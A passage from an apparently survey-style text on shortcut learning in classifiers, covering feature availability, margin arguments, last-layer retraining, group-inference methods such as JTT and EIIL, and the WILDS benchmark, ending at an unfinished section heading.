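Simplicity in this sense does not explain why a network would use one linear feature instead of another. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it. The researchers generated data from two hidden features, a core feature and a proxy, and made the proxy more available by multiplying its signal. Because the features were correlated, even a statistically optimal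 classifier would use the proxy a little, so they measured how much more a network relied on it than that classifier would. When the proxy's signal was 64 times as strong as the core feature's, networks relied on the proxy too much, even though it was right 85% of the time and the core feature was right 90% of the time. This bias was greater in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it, but a single hidden layer was enough to produce it.

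In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more area. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle whose colour was the proxy and a square whose colour was the core feature. A standard image network relied too heavily on the circle's colour when the circle was four times as large as the square, even if that colour was less predictive than the square's. They suggest this may be why networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

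An experiment with Waterbirds complicates that suggestion. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reversed the task, so that the network had to identify the background, with the bird as the proxy. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 73.8% on the usual task. When the training data contained no exceptions to the correlation, the figures were 36.1% and 38.4%, respectively. If the network used the background mainly because it was easier to extract, reversing the task should have raised accuracy much more. One possible explanation is that pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, mostly of objects, had made birds unusually easy for the network to recognize.

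Availability also depends partly on predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of proxies and found that it rose with their correlation with the label. In Waterbirds, landbirds greatly outnumber waterbirds, and this imbalance acted as a second shortcut besides the background. Researchers still lack a common formal definition of a shortcut feature, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out, so results under one measure may not carry over to another.

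In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) treat training as data compression and predict that the feature a network learns depends on the amount of data. Their theory favours the rule that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the rule and then the labels given that rule. If the proxy is wrong on 5% of examples, describing the labels takes about 0.29 bits per example with the proxy and none with a perfect core feature. If the core feature's rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total description after about 3,500 examples. If the proxy matches the label on every example, the labels need no extra bits with either feature, so more data of the same kind never favours the core feature. In a partly synthetic benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that networks changed features in the order the theory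 predicts. More data does not always help, though, because the bits saved on labels can also come to outweigh the longer description of a complex but unreliable cue.

### A two-feature example

In many of these accounts, the core feature is harder to use than the proxy because it is noisier or more complex. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why training fails even when the core feature is linear and always predicts the label correctly. They studied the maximum-margin classifier, which logistic regression converges to on separable data. Its boundary leaves the widest gap to the nearest training examples. Its weight vector w is the shortest for which every example satisfies y(w·x) ≥ 1, where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other.

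Suppose each bird has a core value, positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds, and a background value of +2 for water and −2 for land. The training set contains

- waterbirds on water at (1, 2),
- waterbirds on land at (5, −2),
- landbirds on land at (−1, −2),
- landbirds on water at (−5, 2).

The sign of the core value always gives the right answer. A classifier that uses only this value needs the weights (1, 0), because the nearest examples have a core value of 1 or −1. The weight vector has length 1, so the margin, which is 1 divided by that length, is also 1.

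A classifier with core weight a and background weight b has to satisfy a + 2b ≥ 1 for waterbirds on water and 5a − 2b ≥ 1 for waterbirds on land. The landbirds give the same two conditions. The maximum-margin classifier is the shortest weight vector that satisfies both, and it satisfies them with equality. Adding the two equations gives 6a = 2, so a = 1/3 and b = 1/3. The vector's length is √(2/9), or about 0.47, so the margin is about 2.12, more than twice the margin from the core feature alone. The classifier therefore gives the background the same weight as the bird, even though it could separate the classes using the bird alone.

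On new data, a waterbird on land may have a core value of 1, as is typical of waterbirds on water. Its score is then 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and the classifier labels it a landbird. This error did not appear in training because every bird on the "wrong" background happened to have a core value of 5 or −5, strong enough to outweigh the background. The table shows what happens when that value changes.

| Core value of training waterbirds on land | Core weight | Background weight | Margin | Score of new waterbird on land with core value 1 |
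|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.79 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.12 | −0.33 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.24 | −0.60 |

In the first row, the exceptions are as close to the boundary as the other birds, and the classifier ignores the background. This is true no matter how rare the exceptions are, because repeating a point does not move the boundary. Nagarajan and colleagues noticed that a correlation alone does not make this classifier fail. The exceptions must also be easier to classify by the core feature than the majority are.

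In real data, the examples where the proxy fails tend to need a shorter weight vector on the core features than the full dataset does, because there are few of them. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted maximum-margin classifiers to growing samples of handwritten digits, using only the core features, and found that the weight vector got longer as the sample grew. They suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples near the boundary. A small minority group contains few of these, so a short weight vector is enough to classify it. They call this difference in length a geometric skew, and proved upper and lower bounds on the proxy's weight that rise with the skew.

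### Slow correction and margins

A network trained by gradient descent can also rely on the proxy when there is no geometric skew. In the first row of the table, the maximum-margin classifier gives the background no weight, but training approaches that solution very slowly. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so the first steps change each feature's weight in proportion to its average correlation with the label. If core and proxy values are both ±1 and the proxy is right 95% of the time, the proxy's weight initially grows 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 times as fast as the core feature's. Later steps reduce the proxy's share, but they get smaller as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the ratio of the proxy's contribution to the core feature's falls only as 1 divided by the logarithm of the training time. At that rate, halving the ratio reached at 1,000 steps would take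 until roughly step 1,000,000.

They confirmed the effect in neural networks using two datasets. The first contained two copies of every image, one with a proxy that matched the label and one with a proxy that did not. The second repeated the matching copies ten times. Repeating images doesn't change the geometry of the data, but the networks trained on the second dataset relied more on the proxy.

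Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that a linear model can fail badly without being overparameterized. They trained one on 1,000 examples with 300 features each. The core feature was +1 or −1 and always right, while the proxy was +10 or −10 and right 90% of the time. The other 298 features were noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but only about 30% of new exceptions, the examples where the proxy was wrong. Because the proxy's values were ten times as large, a weight of 0.1 on it had the same effect as a weight of 1 on the core feature. Using the proxy and fitting the exceptions with noise therefore took a shorter weight vector than relying on the core feature alone. The memorization that Sagawa and colleagues described can evidently happen even when the core feature has no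 noise.

The scale of the proxy matters in the two-feature example too. If the background values were ±0.5 instead of ±2, the weights would be 0.8 and 0.4, and the new waterbird on land would score 0.6 and be classified correctly. This seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues, who found linear models relatively unbiased, probably because their classes overlapped. When no boundary separates the classes, logistic regression has a single best fit, and multiplying a feature by ten divides its weight by ten and leaves the predictions unchanged. When many boundaries separate them, the choice among boundaries depends on the length of the weight vector, which changes with the scale of the features. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) fits this account, since whitening rescales features to equal variance and removes the correlations between them.

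Puli and colleagues proposed loss functions that penalize overly large margins, so that all examples end up with about the same margin. A model that relies on the proxy has larger margins on the majority than on the exceptions, so evening out the margins should reduce that reliance. They proved that, on their linear task, a classifier with exactly equal margins uses only the core feature if there are fewer features than examples. But the proof assumes that the core feature is equally strong in every example. In the two-feature example, the classifier with weights both equal to 1/3 gives every training example a margin of exactly 1 and still relies on the background.

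The new losses helped only partly. Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% with ERM to between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds, and from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% on CelebA. Training used no group labels, but the researchers used them to choose settings. Tuning also had a large effect on ERM, whose worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 points across learning rates and penalties. In the best run, the majority and the exceptions had similar losses. Puli and colleagues suggest that high values of both settings may have kept the margins from growing, much as the new losses do.

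### Retraining only the last layer

These explanations leave open whether a network that relies on the background has failed to learn about birds, or has learned about them but uses too little of that knowledge. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on images of birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

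| Training data | Test on ordinary images | Test on birds against grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches label in 50% of images | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches label in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches label in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds against grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network that had never seen an exception recognized birds almost as well as one trained without backgrounds. Its errors on ordinary images came from conflicts between the bird and the background. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for an ordinary image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The earlier layers thus seem to process the two almost separately, and the last layer adds their contributions.

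If so, changing the last layer's weights should fix the problem. Their method, deep feature reweighting, is a form of last-layer retraining that fits a logistic regression to the network's features for a small held-out set with equally many examples from each group. A penalty sets many of the weights to zero. They fitted the regression on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. The next table compares the results with ERM and with published figures for group DRO, in percent.

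| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, retrained | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Retraining closed about three quarters of the gap between ERM and group DRO on MultiNLI, and nearly all of it on the other datasets. Group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set, while retraining needs them only for the held-out set but fits weights to that set directly.

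Kirichenko and colleagues then removed the minority groups from the data used to train the network, and brought them back only to retrain the last layer on balanced examples. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. So a network can represent the core feature even when nothing in its training data distinguishes it from the proxy, and retraining on balanced examples can then teach the last layer which of the two was intended.

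These results also make the margin arguments more relevant to deep networks. Those arguments concern linear classifiers, and a deep network's last layer is a linear classifier on the features from earlier layers. The arguments could therefore explain why that layer gives the proxy so much weight, although in ordinary training the features change at the same time.

### How widely the result holds

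In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on six datasets: the four above, plus satellite images and chest X-rays. They trained networks with ERM, two kinds of fixed reweighting and group DRO, then retrained the last layer of each to compare their features. On Waterbirds, retraining raised ERM from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. After retraining, the best robust method beat ERM by at most one or two points on every dataset. Retraining did not improve the best group DRO models, except on the satellite images, where the held-out data also came from later years. Group DRO's advantage therefore came mostly from a better-weighted last layer.

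Regularization also seems to act on the last layer. Of all the settings tried on CelebA, training without an L2 penalty gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before the last layer was retrained and the highest afterward.

The chest X-rays were an exception. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the proxy was the tube that doctors insert to treat it. Retraining often helped little there, which Izmailov and colleagues take as a sign that the network already weighted its features correctly. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) also tested the method on medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

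Pretraining accounts for much of the success on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on features from three sources, with these worst-group accuracies in percent:

| Source of the features | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| The benchmark's own training data only | 53.9 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet, then the benchmark's training data | 92.9 | 88.3 |

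On Waterbirds, a pretrained network that had never trained on the benchmark did nearly as well as one that had, while a network trained only on the benchmark's 4,795 images did little better than chance. The pretrained network had therefore learned most of what it knew about birds before it encountered the spurious correlation. Izmailov and colleagues found that for a larger pretrained network, training on Waterbirds raised the result only from 94.0% to 94.3%. CelebA is better evidence that networks learn core features from biased data, because the network reached 85.0% there without any pretraining.

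This finding did not always hold on Shah and colleagues' images, which pair a digit with a photograph of a car or truck. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on these images from scratch and then fitted a new last layer. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the new layer could identify the car or truck nearly as well as a network trained on the photographs alone. When the digit always matched, it did about as well as a layer fitted to a network trained only on digits, which reached 61.4%. In that case the network had apparently learned almost nothing specific to the photographs. When a second digit or a piece of clothing replaced the photograph, the new layer could recover the core feature even if the first digit always matched the label. For clothing, though, features learned from digits alone worked about as well.

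Later work has generally built on the method. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) calls last-layer retraining the state-of-the-art approach to group robustness and treats ERM's features as sufficient for all groups. The main objection is theoretical. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) argues that robust training methods rest on several "tenuous assumptions", including the idea that networks learn both features and merely misweight them in the last layer. It analyses nonlinear networks as they train instead of starting from fixed features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits Shah and colleagues' dataset and reports finding networks that do use the photograph, by treating the top ranks in a spectral analysis as the most important features.

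Kirichenko and colleagues' method also needs held-out data with balanced groups, so a developer still has to find examples that break the correlation and know which ones they are.

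## Can a model be made robust without knowing the groups?

Group DRO needs a label for the proxy feature of every training example. Annotators have to record the background behind every bird, or, for CivilComments, every demographic group that a comment mentions. This labelling is expensive, and developers cannot label a proxy they have not thought of. Researchers have therefore tried to identify the minority examples from a trained model's behaviour. Several of their methods recover much of group DRO's benefit on the benchmarks, though most still use group labels to choose their settings.

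### Training twice

The simplest approach treats a model's mistakes as a stand-in for the minority groups. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method (JTT) with four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.
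4. Train a second network on the new set with ERM.

The stopping time matters because a network trained too long memorizes the exceptions, which leaves the error set empty. On Waterbirds, stopping the first network after 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well, and stopping much earlier or later lowered the final worst-group accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
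|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, from about half on MultiNLI to nearly all on CivilComments.

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, which made up 19% of the error set but only 1.2% of the training data. The figures also imply that more than half of the error set consisted of waterbirds on water, where the background agrees with the label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network missed these because waterbirds are rare in general. Upweighting them helped, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each example in the error set with a random one from the same group left accuracy almost unchanged, at 86.0%. JTT thus seems to work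 by changing the balance of the groups, much as explicit balancing does, rather than by finding especially informative images.

### Clusters and environments

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) looked for groups in a network's internal features. If waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water had the same distribution of features, the network would make errors on both at the same rate. A gap in accuracy therefore means the features separate the two groups to some extent, and a clustering algorithm may be able to find them.

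Their method, GEORGE, trains a network with ERM and takes each example's features from the second-to-last layer. It compresses these to a few dimensions and divides each class into clusters. Standard clustering often missed small clusters, which are the most likely to be minority groups, so GEORGE also tries finer divisions and keeps the small clusters that look genuine. It then trains a new network using group DRO, with the clusters as groups.

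GEORGE uses no group labels, even for validation. It raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA, where group DRO with the true groups reached 89.3%. The CelebA cluster that best matched the blond men included about 88% of them, but they made up only about 14% of the cluster. With features from a large pretrained network, the matching cluster was 93% blond men and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. But on the other datasets, the pretrained features worked less well than the ERM network's own.

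Clusters can also reveal a problem that training on them does not solve. On ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs, an ERM network scored 0.957 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The clusters showed that many of the benign lesions had a brightly coloured patch beside them, which made them easy to classify. The score fell to 0.922 without those images, and to 0.875 when the only benign lesions included were those that had required a biopsy. GEORGE found a cluster consisting mostly of the biopsy cases in 70% of runs, without labels for them. Training on the clusters barely changed the two lower scores.

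Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, started from methods that look for features with the same relation to the label in every environment, such as every hospital. Those methods need to know which environment each example came from. The new method (EIIL) infers two environments instead:

1. Train a reference model with ERM.
2. Hold it fixed, and assign the examples to two environments so that the relation between the model's output and the label differs as much as possible between them.
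3. Train a new model with an invariant learning method or group DRO, using the inferred environments.

If the reference model uses only the background, the most different split puts every image whose background matches its label in one environment and the rest in the other. Water backgrounds then always go with waterbirds in the first environment and landbirds in the second, so only the bird predicts the label in both. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. On CivilComments, EIIL raised it from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for group DRO.

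### The worst fraction and mislabeled data

A more direct method, CVaR DRO, needs no first model. It minimizes the average loss over a chosen fraction α of the training examples, those with the highest current loss. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Because it covers the worst examples, it is an upper limit on the average loss of any group that makes up at least a share α of the data. Keeping it low would protect a minority group of that size without anyone having to identify it.

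But the guarantee covers every set of that size, including sets of examples that have nothing in common. If 2% of the labels in Waterbirds were wrong, about 96 images would be mislabeled, more than the 56 images of waterbirds on land. A model that recognized every bird correctly would have its highest losses on the mislabeled images, and the objective would push it to memorize their wrong labels.

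Even on the ordinary benchmarks, CVaR DRO did much worse than JTT. In Liu and colleagues' tests, CVaR DRO's worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. One reason may be that it selects new examples at every step. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among the selected examples fluctuated between 1% and 10%. When Liu and colleagues made JTT recompute its error set every 10 passes through the data, its accuracy fell to 77.1%. Recomputing every 50 passes gave 88.6%.

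*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) trains a model for the worst case, but only over groups that a simple rule can describe. A second model, the adversary, gives each training example a weight between 0 and 1 and is trained to put high weights on examples with high losses. Its only inputs are the example's label and the main network's features, and a penalty keeps its rule simple, for instance by limiting it to a linear function with small coefficients. ("Bitrate" refers to the number of bits needed to describe the rule.) Such a rule can pick out waterbirds with forest behind them, but not a random scattering of mislabeled images.

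The constraint raised worst-group accuracy from 75.5% to 86.4% on Waterbirds and from 64.7% to 80.4% on CelebA, about the same as JTT. When the researchers added random label errors to the two training sets, the constraint clearly outperformed both JTT and CVaR DRO. JTT is vulnerable to these errors too, because its first network also misclassifies mislabeled examples and its second then trains on many copies of them. On satellite images from later years and tissue slides from new hospitals, the constraint performed about the same as ERM.

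### Group labels in the validation set

Liu and colleagues chose JTT's stopping time and number of copies, along with the settings of every other method they compared, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They then repeated the selection using average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent. Learning from Failure is an earlier method that trains a deliberately biased network alongside the final one.

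| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 62.5 | 40.6 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 44.1 | 24.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 64.4 | 62.0 | 36.1 |

When tuned without group labels, all three methods did worse than ERM tuned with them (72.6% and 47.2%). Tuning for average accuracy tended to select weaker regularization and longer training, which make it easier for a network to memorize the exceptions.

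The validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, JTT reached 86.9% when Liu and colleagues tuned it on 119 labeled images, though it reached 76.0% with half as many. But the Waterbirds validation set is balanced across backgrounds, so 119 images would include about 13 waterbirds on land, compared with one or two if the set had the same proportions as the training set.

A balanced validation set carries information about the groups even without group labels. By default, Sohoni and colleagues reweighted the Waterbirds validation set to match the training proportions. When they left it balanced, GEORGE's worst-group accuracy rose from 76.2% to 83.3%, close to the 83.8% it reached when they used the true validation groups to decide when to stop training. The balanced set did not help ERM, which scored 60.7%. EIIL also depended on group labels indirectly. Where they could, Creager and colleagues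 reused settings that earlier researchers had found effective, and on CivilComments they tuned for worst-group accuracy.

### Why the data cannot identify the spurious feature

Training a robust model requires some information beyond the training images and their labels. When the correlation is complete, a developer who wants to classify birds and one who wants to classify backgrounds have the same images with the same labels, so any method that uses only these data gives both the same model. For a waterbird on land, one developer wants the answer "water" and the other wants "land", so the model's accuracies for the two developers on such images must add up to 100%, and it can't do well for both.

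The 240 exceptions in Waterbirds help show which feature is intended, but they are not enough on their own. They fit a task in which the bird determines the label and the background is a proxy, but they also fit one in which the background determines the label and 5% of the labels are wrong. In the first case the 240 images are the most useful in the dataset and should get more weight, while in the second they are mislabelled and should get less. One could choose the bird because it accounts for every label, but that rule fails whenever the intended feature predicts the label less reliably than the proxy does.

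Creager and colleagues studied such a case using coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but 25% of the labels were flipped at random, so even a model that recognised every digit would match only 75% of the labels. The digit's colour matched the label 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing. ERM learned to predict from the colour and reached 13.8% test accuracy. EIIL reached 68.4% because its reference model relied on the proxy, as the method requires.

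They then reduced the label noise. With fewer than 10% of the labels flipped, shape predicted the label better than colour did. ERM learned shape and did well, but EIIL failed. Its environments now separated examples by whether the shape matched the label, so the second stage presumably learned not to rely on shape. EIIL worked at every noise level when the researchers specified the spurious feature themselves, by supplying a reference model written to use only colour.

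The other methods also rely on assumptions that the data do not guarantee. JTT assumes that a network learns the proxy before the exceptions, GEORGE assumes that the groups form clusters in the network's features, and bitrate-constrained DRO assumes that a simple rule separates the groups. These assumptions are reasonable for a benchmark with one obvious proxy. A developer with a new dataset has less reason to trust them, and the usual way to check them is to label some groups.

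### Wrong or incomplete groups

Group labels do not have to be perfect. As described earlier, group DRO still worked fairly well on CelebA when its groups were defined by lipstick instead of gender. On CivilComments, Liu and colleagues measured accuracy over 16 overlapping groups but trained group DRO with only four, based on whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any demographic group. Group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods they tested. GEORGE improved on ERM by 13 points on Waterbirds, even though only about a fifth of the images in its best cluster for waterbirds on land showed waterbirds on land.

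Inferred groups can work better than the ones supplied with a dataset. The coloured digits came with two training environments, in which the colour matched the label 80% and 90% of the time. Invariant learning scored 65.5% with these environments and three points more with the ones EIIL inferred. The supplied environments were accurate, but they differed too little to show clearly that colour was unreliable.

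A missing group is harder to handle, since group DRO offers no guarantee for a group nobody defined. Two-stage methods can also fail at the first stage. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that JTT's first model may overfit, and that inaccurate environments may prevent EIIL's second stage from learning anything invariant.

### Finding groups when data are scarce

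In April 2026, Delzer and Bender also tested group inference on their small, strongly skewed datasets. They had built nine datasets from five image tasks. Eight had 800 training and 200 validation images, with a proxy that matched the label in 98% of the images in one or both classes. Each minority group in these eight had eight training and two validation images. The ninth was a naturally skewed set of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which follicle size was a proxy for growth stage. They trained a small network on each dataset with ERM and then tried to correct it, using either the true group labels or group labels inferred from explanations of the network's predictions.

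The inference method, called SpRAy, computes a heatmap for each image showing which parts influenced the prediction. It then places similar heatmaps close together so a person can look for clusters that reflect use of the proxy. This produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender had to draw most of the clusters by hand. Some clusters reflected other patterns in the data. When gender was the proxy for blond hair, the images often grouped by background colour instead, and on one set of tissue slides, they grouped by a black bar that appeared in a few images.

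The next table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent on the five datasets with usable labels. "Both classes" means the proxy matched the label in 98% of the examples in each class, and "one class" means it did so in only one class.

| Task and proxy | Uncorrected | Group DRO, true groups | Group DRO, inferred groups | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness (both classes) | 1.8 | 50.3 | 49.0 | 88.3 |
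| Brightness of a square; background brightness (one class) | 12.0 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 78.0 |
| Smiling; strength of a watermark (both classes) | 7.3 | 4.8 | 40.8 | 51.2 |
| Tumour tissue; hospital's colour cast (one class) | 42.1 | 75.6 | 38.6 | 36.2 |
| Follicle stage; follicle size (natural skew) | 48.1 | 66.7 | 59.3 | 66.7 |

On the squares, the inferred labels were almost perfect and worked nearly as well as the true ones. On the tissue slides, the true labels produced a gain of 33 points and the inferred ones a small loss. For smiling, the inferred groups did far better than the true ones, but better labels cannot be the reason. SpRAy assigned 30 images to one of the minority groups in that dataset, and only 20% of them belonged there. Delzer and Bender attribute such fluctuations mainly to the unreliable tuning mentioned earlier. A group with two validation images can only have an accuracy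 of 0%, 50% or 100%.

The most consistent method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. It alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has not, the network was relying on something irrelevant, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. CFKD had the best average accuracy across groups on six of the nine datasets. But the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, so it had already learned which feature was right. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

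### Latent groups as part of the model

In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (June 2026), Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues returned to the idea that errors reveal minority groups. Their method, the neural classification tree, first trains a network on the ordinary labels. It then splits each class into an "easy" branch for correctly classified examples and a "hard" branch for the rest, and trains the network to predict the branch as well as the class. The process can repeat, for up to three rounds of training in all. The finished model keeps the branches, so each prediction also indicates whether the input resembles the easy or the hard examples of its class.

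A short calculation shows when the first split should work. Let ρ be the share of examples whose proxy matches the label, and let ε be the chance that the first network departs from the proxy on any given example. The minority groups' share of the errors is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) ]

If the proxy matches the label in 95% of training examples (ρ = 0.95) and the first network departs from the proxy 2% of the time (ε = 0.02), minority groups make up 72% of the network's errors. At ε = 0.2 they make up only 17%, so the first network has to follow the proxy very closely for its errors to come mostly from minority groups. In practice the share can be lower than 72%. On Waterbirds, minority groups made up about 46% of JTT's error set.

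The hard branches nevertheless captured 82% of landbirds on water, 74% of waterbirds on land and 73% of blond men. Garg and colleagues chose settings without group labels, using the lowest validation accuracy among the groups the tree predicts. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT. The CelebA result is more impressive because its validation set has about the same proportions as its training set, while the Waterbirds validation set was balanced. They also list results of 92.5% and 84.4% for ExMap, which clusters heatmaps and uses no group labels. Heatmaps can evidently reveal groups on these larger datasets, even though they often failed with eight minority examples.

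The gains did not extend to every dataset. On the skin lesions without coloured patches, the tree scored 0.924, ERM 0.922 and JTT 0.862. On a digit task where one digit was rare, the tree did no better than ERM. Garg and colleagues note that the routing fails when the minority's features are easy to learn, because the first network then makes too few errors on those examples to separate them.

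## What did WILDS find on shifts that occur in practice?

In Waterbirds, researchers chose the proxy and set how often it matched the label. In practice, a hospital that installs a tumour detector trained elsewhere knows only that its own slides may look different. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, with help from specialists who had encountered them in their fields. Models trained in the standard way lost accuracy under the shift on all ten datasets, and methods meant to prevent such losses clearly helped on only one.

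### Why a new benchmark

Most tests of robustness at the time used artificial changes, such as pasting birds onto new backgrounds, colouring handwritten digits, or training a network on cartoons and testing it on photographs. These tests isolate a single cause, but Koh and colleagues cite evidence that success on them does not always carry over to shifts that occur in practice. Networks that perform well on corrupted images can still fail on photographs from another dataset, and one method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images.

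They chose datasets by three criteria:

- The shift had to cause a large drop in the performance of a standard model.
- The task, the split into training and test data, and the measure of success had to reflect a real use.
- The training data had to offer some "leverage", since no model can cope with arbitrary changes. Every dataset therefore has training examples from several sources and records the source of each one.

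These sources, called domains, can be hospitals, cameras or demographic groups. Camelyon17, a tumour dataset, tests domain generalization because its test images come from a new hospital. CivilComments, the set of online comments, tests subpopulation shift. Some datasets test both. FMoW, a collection of satellite images, tests a network on images from later years than its training data and also scores it on the region where it does worst.

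### Four of the datasets

Camelyon17 contains about 456,000 small images of lymph node tissue, and the task is to tell whether each shows a tumour. The images come from 50 microscope slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data, the fourth the validation data and the fifth the test data. The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides, which changes the colours. Networks trained with ERM reached 93.2% accuracy on held-out images from the training slides and 70.3% on images from the fifth hospital.

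The size of that drop depends partly on the choice of hospital. Koh and colleagues tested on the fifth hospital, whose images looked most distinctive. Accuracy at the fourth was 84.9%. The drop also depends on the random seed. When they tuned the networks on the training hospitals alone, accuracy there was 98.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between runs. At the fifth hospital it was 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.9. D'Amour and colleagues called this pattern underspecification, but it was not typical of WILDS. Averaged over eight of the datasets, results varied only slightly more after the shift (2.6 points) than before it (2.0).

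iWildCam is closer to Waterbirds. It has 203,029 photographs from 323 motion-activated cameras, and the task is to name the animal or report that there is none. Each camera has a fixed background and its own usual visitors, so a network can learn to associate a species with a place. Koh and colleagues trained on 243 cameras and tested on 48 others. They scored networks by macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms into one score per species and then averages over species, so that a rare species counts as much as a common one. The score fell from 47.0 on the training cameras to 31.0 on the new ones. Plain accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%, which suggests that the rare species suffered most.

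CivilComments has 448,000 comments, annotated for mentions of eight identities. Splitting the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic gives the 16 overlapping groups that Liu and colleagues also used. An ERM network classified 92.2% of all comments correctly, but only 56.0% of those in its worst group. Toxic comments that mentioned one of the less common religions were among the hardest to classify.

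The FMoW task is to classify a building or a piece of land into one of 62 categories. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards. On images of new locations from the training years, the ERM network was 69.1% accurate in Africa, which was better than in most other regions. On the later images, its accuracy was 32.3% in Africa and between 55% and 60% in every other region. A developer who had checked each region only on images from the training years would have had no warning of this. Africa had few training images, but that cannot fully explain the drop, because Oceania also had few and its accuracy held up much better. Koh and colleagues suggest that land use in Africa may be more distinctive and may have changed more over the period.

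### How much of a drop the shift explains

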